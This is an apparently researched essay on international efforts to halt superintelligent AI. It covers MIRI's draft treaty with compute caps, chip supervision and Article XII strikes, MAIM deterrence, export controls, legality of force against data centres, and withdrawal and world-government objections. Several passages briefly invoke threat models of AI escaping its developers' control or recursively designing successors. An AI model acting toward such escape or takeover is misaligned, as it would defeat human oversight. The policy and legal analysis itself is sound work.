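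After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither the incident channel nor the Shenzhen understanding limits the systems that either country may train.

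The United States has tightened its own controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in third countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

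According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions.

American officials wrote this rule to protect American security, and it does not enforce any standard that other states have agreed to. It applies based on where a company is headquartered, regardless of the size of the company's training runs. It is also hard to reconcile with proposals that need China as a founding member.

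### The Institute's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. It would halt progress towards ASI until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist and describe its numbers as guesses.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Either could veto any decision, and they would jointly appoint the head of a technical body that would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other parties could recommend amendments, and the council would have to send those parties its own proposals with an explanation. But an amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it, so a country that joined would be accepting in advance whatever the two powers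 later decided.

This arrangement would let the rules change quickly in a fast-moving field. It would also give a government that fears ASI a defensible reason to stay out. Stilz's objection to a few great powers writing climate rules for everyone is stronger here, although the council could admit new members.

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total, often called compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and inspectors can check it before training begins. The draft sets these limits:

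| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would stop work that many companies already do. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. They set the limit low because better methods keep letting developers achieve more with the same compute.

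To enforce these limits, members would track chips. The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a supervised facility. Large data centres could stay in place and admit monitors, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

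The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unsupervised cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves now, and 16 chips could finish it in a week. A non-signatory that published such methods would escape the chip limits itself and also weaken them inside member states.

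### What the draft does about outsiders

Article I requires each party to ensure that it "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to dissuade or prevent ASI development in states that do not join. It also allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capabilities" that could lead to ASI if unsupervised.

The promise to assist goes further than the NPT, under which nuclear-weapon states commit only to not helping others acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a similar promise would be too weak, because even one success anywhere would be unacceptable.

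Under *pacta tertiis*, a state that never signed would keep its right to own chips and build factories, even though the provision on chips is worded as if it bound outsiders. The provision can work only as a promise among members about what they will sell and oppose, much as the Antarctic Treaty obliges its parties to try to prevent anyone from acting against its principles.

Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. Other advanced chips, such as those in phones, would also need authorisation before going to a non-party. The council would have to approve every transfer of equipment for making AI chips, including transfers between members, because a government could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

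A company in a non-party state could still rent chips inside a member state, where monitors would check that it respected the training limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access if necessary, and could also cut outsiders off from AI models. The draft encourages but does not require members to help one another watch for dangerous projects in non-party states. Article XII would allow force as a last resort.

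Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the draft has no general exemption for non-parties that meet the members' standards. The commentary does suggest special treatment for Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

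That arrangement could serve any state willing to accept inspectors but not to sign. Without it, a university in a country that simply had not joined would struggle to buy a few AI chips. The ban on chip sales is easier to defend than Nordhaus's tariff, because members would have reason to keep it even if the outsider never joined. That reason largely disappears, however, once the outsider admits inspectors.

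### Certification and Chips for Peace

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of pressure in 2023, which they called jurisdictional certification. A new international organisation would set standards for civilian AI and certify states, not companies, by checking whether their laws and regulators upheld the standards. Members would refuse an uncertified state's goods if AI was used to make them, and could also refuse to sell it chips. This addresses the fear of undercutting, since a firm that escaped the rules would lose its customers in member states.

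The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe relied more on rewards in "Chips for Peace" (2024). He proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and control exports of chips and cloud computing so that non-members could not undercut them. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the creation of the IAEA.

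| Proposal | Who would lead | What an outsider would lose | Closest earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's draft | United States and China | Chips and the equipment to make them | NPT and nuclear export controls |
| Jurisdictional certification | Members of a new organisation | Markets for goods made with AI, and possibly chips | Trade bans of the Montreal Protocol |
| Chips for Peace | United States and its allies | Chips, cloud computing and shared benefits | Atoms for Peace and the NPT |

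Most of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are nuclear. Their preamble follows the NPT's, their council is modeled on the IAEA's board, and their supervision of chips resembles the agency's use of cameras and seals at nuclear plants. They cite the NPT's rules on nuclear material, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the United States' own chip controls as precedents for the ban on sales to outsiders. Challenge inspections, which one party can request of another, come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The commentary on the articles mentions the Montreal Protocol only as a treaty that the United States implemented by amending its clean-air law.

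Like the Protocol, the draft makes trade in a controlled item depend on membership. It lacks the Protocol's ban on buying from non-members, which jurisdictional certification would add. That ban would face the same detection problem that stopped the Protocol's parties from restricting goods made with CFCs, since a shirt designed with AI, for example, carries no trace of the AI.

Certifying whole countries would spare officials from testing each item, but they would still have to decide which goods the ban covered. So much ordinary work now involves AI that a literal reading of the ban would bar most of a country's exports. A ban on AI services from uncertified states would be easier to apply and would target the danger much more directly.

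The nuclear model is vulnerable to pressure for exemptions, as India's exemption from the suppliers' rules showed. A coalition of chip sellers would face the same pressure from a friendly non-signatory with a large market. The Institute's draft offers some protection, since China and the United States could each veto favours to the other's allies.

### Whether much enforcement is needed

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that an agreement on ASI might need very little enforcement. They were answering people who want the United States to race to build ASI, and who assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, Katzke and Futerman replied, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The winner could also lose control of a system able to defeat the armies of great powers.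 Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. They concluded that each state should prefer that nobody build ASI.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

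With these payoffs, a state needs little trust in the other to hold back. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, especially as an ASI project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see. They quote a 2023 article in which the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They answer that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of such a conflict "may be enforcement enough".

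The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If a government expects to control ASI and values racing alone at 12, it is better off racing whatever the other state does. Such governments are the most likely to stay out of an agreement, so the argument is weakest for the states that an agreement would have to be enforced against.

The model also has only two players. Suppose a state has 20 possible rivals and each independently holds back with a probability of 90 per cent. There is about a 12 per cent chance that all of them hold back, which on the same payoffs is just enough to make holding back the state's better choice. But there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them races. Such an agreement could therefore fail to prevent ASI even if every member had good reason to keep it.

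Scher and colleagues share some of this optimism. They expect nearly every state to join a coalition led by the United States and China once governments understand the risks, and they want chip controls for the rest. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less compute. The draft's research limits are meant to prevent such advances.

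### Chips compared with CFCs

Trade exclusion depends mainly on members controlling the market and outsiders lacking alternatives. AI chips meet both conditions better than ozone-depleting chemicals did. South Korea could probably have made all the ozone-depleting chemicals it needed, but hardly any country could make all the AI chips it needs. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory that AI chips use.

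China is the main exception, because it has a growing chip industry. An agreement led by the United States and its allies, as O'Keefe proposed, could therefore leave out the state best able to manage without their chips. The Institute's draft avoids this by including China from the start, but it would also need Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have no seat on its council.

In other respects chips are harder to control than CFCs. A country cut off from CFCs soon runs short, because factories use them up and refrigerators need refilling, but chips keep working for several years after sales stop. CFCs must also cross a border in a container, whereas a developer can use foreign chips over the internet, as reflected in the American rule of November 2026, and can send a finished model abroad as a file.

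Small leaks also matter more for AI than they did for CFCs. Each smuggled tonne of CFCs did only its own share of the damage, but one successful ASI project would be enough to cause the disaster an agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think authorities could probably find sites with 10,000 chips easily but might find it quite difficult to detect clusters of fewer than 100. At the speed they assume, 100 H100s would pass the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. They set that level low enough to leave a safety margin, so crossing it once would probably not produce anything dangerous, but the margin shrinks as training methods improve.

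Members would also give up more, because large training runs, unlike CFCs, have no known substitute. They could keep using the AI they already had, but they would go without further advances, perhaps for decades. Losing access to chips is a much heavier penalty than the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club, but the rewards a government might expect from ASI are also larger.

With the United States and China on the same side, few outside states could retaliate effectively against the members. The greater risk is a quarrel between the two. Each would hold a veto over the whole agreement, and the United States is already using chip controls against China.

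## Sabotage and force against an outsider's AI project

Denying chips to an outsider might not stop its AI project, because it could smuggle chips, make its own or use those it already has. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore allows member states to use cyber operations and military strikes as a last resort. Other writers expect governments to threaten such attacks even without a treaty.

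### What Article XII would permit

Under Article XII of the draft, any member may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working towards ASI in breach of the agreement's rules, or imminently intends to. The target may be a member or an outsider. Owning unregistered chips alone would not be enough, because the activity must be aimed at ASI. The article contains no test for distinguishing an ASI project from other large AI projects.

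Before it attacks, a member should normally try milder measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that thought a rival was months away from ASI would almost certainly call that time-sensitive.

The attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or the attacker decides that the threat is over. These rules would have ruled out much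 of the 2026 war on Iran, which also targeted the country's political leaders.

The article's weakest part is its review procedure. The Executive Council reviews an attack only after it happens. If the council finds the attack unjustified, it can call for sanctions, require more monitoring of the attacker, or make the attacker give up AI hardware. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. The draft also requires the council's consensus for a surprise inspection of a member's site, but members don't need that consensus to bomb a site.

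Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit. They spelled theirs out because they think clear threats deter better and written limits may prevent abuse. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft's inspections, dispute procedure and rules on withdrawal as alternatives to military conflict. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Article XII still applies to it if it later works towards ASI.

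### What members cannot agree on an outsider's behalf

Members would promise one another not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate, but a hold-out would have made no such promise. Article XII refers to activities "in violation of" the agreement, which a state that never joined cannot violate.

The UN Charter's ban on force protects the hold-out, and under Article 103, members' Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other treaty. Each state that signed the draft would therefore still owe the hold-out a duty not to attack it, however many states signed. Signatories could also face conflicting duties, because the draft requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI, but international law would forbid them to assist a strike if it were aggression.

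The Security Council could remove the hold-out's protection by authorising force. The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes, so they would have to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to use theirs. The draft lists an appeal to the Council only as one step a member might try before acting alone.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN inspectors. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the NPT, so none of these cases supports a right to attack a state that never joined a treaty.

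### Deterrence without a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different approach, based on deterrence, with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that great powers would not let a rival build ASI unopposed, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore threaten to disable the project before it succeeded, and that threat would discourage a bid for dominance.

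They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens to strike first rather than to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

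The threats would escalate in stages, from spying through covert interference, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to threats against things unconnected with AI. The proposers want governments to explain these stages to one another in advance, build large data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services. They hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

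Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires no treaty, so a state cannot escape it by refusing to sign. Any state that races to build artificial superintelligence exposes itself to attack by any other state able to reach its data centres. In practice this favours powerful states, because the United States could credibly threaten a project in a small country, but few small countries could threaten an American one.

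### Whether the threats would work

The first difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. The proposers' main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that waiting for this would leave almost no time to react. A developer could also approach it gradually, giving AI a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. The article prefers earlier limits on chip factories and concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

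Rivals may also be unable to see how far a project has progressed, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may only delay a project. By MIRI's account, Stuxnet probably affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the article's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress. If the threat of delay does not deter a state, the attacker has to threaten something worse, such as general hostilities, which increases the danger of escalation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes a related objection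 from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that a state may as well continue its project and see whether the attack comes, because giving the project up would be about as bad as having it destroyed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from a recursion to ASI at months or years, leaving time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. Even a threat that did not stop a determined state could make it spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. On escalation, they argue that the race for ASI creates the danger and that agreed stages of pressure reduce it.

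The reply to the objection about vagueness works better for great powers than for other states. The United States and China have intelligence services and channels for asking what the other will tolerate. A smaller government might not learn that it had crossed a line until the attack began.

Escalation is the harder problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the two leading AI states both have nuclear weapons. It adds that leaders in a crisis might be handling large amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure, which makes miscalculation more likely.

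Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates the chance that China could deter a United States that was ahead in developing ASI. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had ASI. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American work by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of success (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The inputs are personal guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step seems more likely than not.

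Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make itself more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint.

A 2026 variant of MAIM would spread the power to halt projects among many states. An international body would gather most advanced computing into a few monitored sites, and members would share remote off-switches for the chips. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could trigger a shutdown, so no great power could shield its own project. Each state would keep the option of a missile strike in case the international body itself became dangerous. The arrangement would do little about an outsider, whose chips might have no off-switch. Members could respond to a state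 that refused to co-operate only by excluding it or using force.

### Whether training a model is an armed attack

A state may defend itself against an armed attack and, on the anticipatory view, an imminent one. Training a model uses no force against anyone. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American lawyers, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that it was "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about ordinary AI research in 2024. ASI would be more dangerous, but that alone would not make researching it an attack.

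A government that wants ASI to subdue its rivals would still have to finish the system and then decide to use it. A state that struck before then would need the last-window argument, which requires proof of intention as well as ability. Hendrycks and Khoja try to establish intention by treating a bid for ASI dominance as something close to an act of war. This might fit a government that had announced such an aim, but it fits badly if the government says it wants new medicines, as most hold-outs probably would.

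The other danger is that the developer loses control. In Nozick's terms, this strengthens the moral case for intervening, because the harm could happen without any further decision to do wrong. But it weakens the legal case, because an accident is not an armed attack. A state that recklessly built a system it could not control might breach its customary duty to prevent serious harm to others. That could justify countermeasures, which must not involve force. A state facing grave and imminent peril can also plead necessity, but the International Law Commission did not let that plea excuse breaches of peremptory norms, which include the ban on aggression.

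Some cyber sabotage falls below the level of force and so needs no claim of self-defence. According to Corn and Jensen, it may still be unlawful intervention if it aims to coerce another state on matters that state is entitled to decide. A government that secretly slowed a rival's work and demanded nothing might therefore stay within the law, but MAIM relies on deterrence, which requires the government to make its demand known.

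Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rules to change as governments come to understand ASI. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Such a change is possible, but governments would have to accept the new rule as law, and most still do not accept preventive force after more than forty years of strikes on nuclear sites.

Even a state with a good claim of self-defence must choose lawful targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike in Bahrain damaged a third. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres were still not working normally eleven days later. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a civilian object unless armed forces use it, or will use it, in a way that contributes to military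 action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. A centre does not become a target just because someone once trained a military model there. A company's training run would therefore be a doubtful target, even if its government hoped to benefit later.

Many data centres serve both civilian and military customers. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, and they do not count damage to its civilian parts when judging whether an attack is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count that damage. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers whether states should have to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings.

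### Weak evidence and innocent sites

Article XII does not specify how strong "credible evidence" must be. This matters because intelligence agencies could flag more innocent sites than guilty ones. Suppose members suspect 1,000 sites outside the agreement, of which 5 per cent are working towards ASI. If their agencies flag 90 per cent of the guilty sites and 10 per cent of the innocent ones, they will flag 45 guilty sites and 95 innocent ones.

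| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working towards ASI | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Innocent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, or 32 per cent, are guilty. The agencies correctly judge 90 per cent of the guilty sites and 90 per cent of the innocent ones, but there are so many more innocent sites that false alarms outnumber correct flags. If half of the suspected sites were guilty, the same agencies would be right about 90 per cent of the sites they flagged.

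The members could reduce the errors by checking a second source. If it were independent and equally accurate, and they acted only on sites that both sources had flagged, about 81 per cent of those sites would be guilty. But secret reports often share an origin, so a second report may repeat the first one's mistake. With one source, 90 per cent of flagged sites would be guilty only if the agencies flagged no more than about 0.5 per cent of innocent sites.

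An inspection would be a much better second check. A hold-out has no duty to allow one, but an innocent government would have a strong reason to if the alternative were an air strike. Refusal would be some evidence of guilt, but not conclusive, because many governments keep military or commercial secrets in their data centres.

A supporter of strikes could answer that a 32 per cent chance of guilt is more than enough when the danger is human extinction. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because about one in 170 of the unflagged sites in the example is also guilty, and high enough stakes would justify bombing those too. The calculation must also include the people each strike would kill and the chance of starting a war, which could itself be catastrophic if the host country or its ally had nuclear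 weapons.

### Data centres compared with reactors

| | Reactor for making plutonium | Data centre for training AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The building, its cooling and sometimes its fuel | The building, its heat and its power use, but seldom what it is computing |
| Civilian uses | Research and electricity | Banking, deliveries and many other online services |
| Copies | Nobody can copy plutonium | Anyone with access can copy a trained model's weights |
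| Dispersal | Usually depends on one large plant | Possible across several sites, with some loss of efficiency |
| What a strike leaves | Scientists, designs and unused uranium | Researchers, known methods, copied models and chips elsewhere |

The largest training sites are easy to find, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Establishing what a site is doing is much harder, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Inspectors at Osirak could count fuel rods, but a foreign government watching a data centre by satellite has nothing comparable to count.

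The timing of a strike also differs between reactors and data centres. Israel argued that it had to bomb Osirak before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would spread fallout. Bombing a working data centre releases no fallout, so an attacker has less reason to hurry. But destroying the data centre where a dangerous model was trained does little good once the developer has copied the model elsewhere.

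Syria's hidden uranium was of little use once the reactor it was meant to fuel had been destroyed, but a model's weights remain useful wherever there are enough chips to run them, and researchers keep their knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An attack on a building would leave most of that expertise intact. The survivors might then spread their work across smaller sites or move it to fortified ones, just as the raid on Osirak drove Iraq's nuclear programme into hiding.

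A strike on an outsider's advanced chips could do more lasting damage than the 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor. Iraq found new suppliers, but an outsider could not easily replace its chips while the members controlled production. The damage would last mainly in countries that depend on imported chips, and export controls can restrain those countries without bombing. China is the most likely exception to this dependence, and it has nuclear weapons, which would make a strike more dangerous.

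## What is lost when no state can stay outside

Export controls, sanctions and air strikes can all be used to make a state follow rules it never accepted. Even if they worked perfectly and hurt nobody, governments and people would lose the ability to escape a regime by staying out of it or leaving it.

### How coercing hold-outs empties withdrawal

A right to stay out of a treaty is valuable only if staying out changes what a state has to do. If the members can force a non-member to follow the same rules, that state gains nothing by refusing to sign and loses any vote on the rules.

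If a regime enforces its rules against states that never joined, it can do the same to members that withdraw, so the right to withdraw means as little as the right not to join. Members that support coercion may overlook this because they do not want to leave at the time. They will care about it if the regime later makes a serious mistake, or if a few powerful members start using it for their own ends.

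How much states lose depends on the kind of pressure they face. Trade bans penalize leaving without making it impossible. In the invented tipping game that illustrated Barrett's argument, a member that left after every state had joined would lose 40 units more than it saved. That margin holds a useful treaty together, but it also means each member would tolerate up to 40 units of waste or abuse before leaving.

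If the members are ready to use force, a state may be unable to escape the regime no matter what it is willing to give up. The closest existing case is North Korea, which the Security Council ordered in 2006 to meet the obligations of NPT parties whether or not it had lawfully left the treaty.

### Leaving the Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would make leaving harder than any of the treaties it draws on. Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date, and a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention use the same formula but require about three months' notice, while the draft requires twelve.

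During those twelve months, the departing state must help the others certify that after it leaves it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous AI. It must also surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and Article XII continues to apply to it.

Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for these conditions and mention harsher ones that governments could add. The United States and China could put switches in each other's clusters, so that either could shut the other's down permanently. Manufacturers could fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several parties, who could withhold it from a state that left.

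The conditions make sense if the only reason to leave is to build ASI, but a government might also want to leave because inspectors had passed its companies' secrets to competitors, or because the council had changed the rules. Under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rule, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, so a dissenter can stay in the treaty on the old terms. The council's amendments would bind every party, so a dissenter could avoid them only by leaving, and would then lose even the clusters that run existing AI services.

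This exit rule may also discourage governments from joining if they are unsure whether they will want to stay. A state that leaves must give up its chips, whereas one that never joined keeps any it already owns unless someone takes or destroys them.

A milder rule would let a state that left keep its clusters as long as inspectors could check what the clusters were computing. The state could later expel the inspectors, as North Korea did shortly before it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and start a banned training run before anyone could respond. The members would have to judge whether they could act in time, and acting in time would be easier if the state could not make its own chips.

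### What an outside provides

The most important thing a state outside a regime can offer is refuge. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany and spent years without a nationality, wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that refugees after the First World War "were welcomed nowhere", and that once they had left their state they were stateless and had no rights. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, she argued that the calamity was the loss of any community willing and able to guarantee any rights. Even slaves, she thought, had belonged to some sort of human community, because others needed their labour.

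The refugees Arendt described lived in a world of many separate states, which turned them away. The existence of many states is therefore not enough to provide refuge. People also need at least one state that has different rules and will let them in.

Having somewhere outside to go can also help people put pressure on their rulers. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave or complain, and that leaders often take complaints more seriously when the complainers could leave. He also noted that leaving can weaken protest, because those who go may be the people who would have protested most. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he suggested that the region's generous tradition of asylum had helped to quiet criticism.

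The American law professor Ilya Somin applied a similar idea to the whole world in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017). He supported globalisation but opposed a world government, partly because nobody could emigrate from it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes the same argument and adds that voters' ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would be worse in a global one.

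Where countries follow different policies, people can also compare the results. The American economist Bryan Caplan thought such comparisons had helped to end totalitarian rule. In extracts from a book chapter posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. He argued that totalitarian states must expose their future leaders to foreign influences to keep up with freer rivals, and that those leaders may then lose faith in the system. A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would not have this problem.

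Outside states can also defeat a tyranny, as they did Nazi Germany. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan holds that past totalitarian regimes ended either through foreign defeat or through a change of leader. In *World Government*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson similarly thought that a world government could more easily preserve itself, even if it did harm, because it would have no outside threats. Arendt's theory supports this too, since according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism*, total rule in her sense presupposes that one movement has conquered the whole world.

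Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. One route he feared was that exaggerated fears of doom would lead the world's governments to unite, and he warned that "unification itself is the greater threat". But he wrote in Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, though it is considering only a tyranny that never ends, and it thinks some increase in global co-operation is worth the danger. A later version of its article notes that a lasting tyranny would have to eliminate both foreign competition and resistance at home, and that no totalitarian state has come close (80,000 Hours).

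### Kant and Rawls on a world state

Kant, who denied that states may force one another into a federation, also warned against a single world state. He wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that such a state would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

Scholars disagree about what Kant was warning against. Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by violence, and the philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* argues that violent origins alone would not make a state despotic, since Kant accepted that civil societies had usually begun in violence. If that is right, his warning would apply even to a world state that every country had joined willingly.

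In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil conflict as regions tried to win back their freedom. He proposed a society of independent peoples instead, but he would have allowed sanctions, and in grave cases force, against aggressive or severely oppressive states. Rejecting a world state is therefore compatible with coercing some hold-outs.

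A treaty on one dangerous activity is also much narrower than a world state. Kant and Rawls worried about a government with authority over everything its subjects do, so their warnings apply to a regime only to the extent that it acquires such authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Rousseau the further objection that the evils committed in setting up a world government could outweigh its benefits. That objection applies even to a narrow regime if its members bomb hold-outs into compliance.

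### When there may be no safe outside

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a strong reason for accepting these losses. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been useful or only moderately harmful, but a later one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

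Bostrom gives the example of a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Some people would do so even if it were illegal. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve co-ordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy everything.

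Suppose that a single misuse of some biological technique could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom argues that even one state without adequate safeguards would then be unacceptable. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if its government is otherwise admirable and refuses the safeguards because it cares about privacy.

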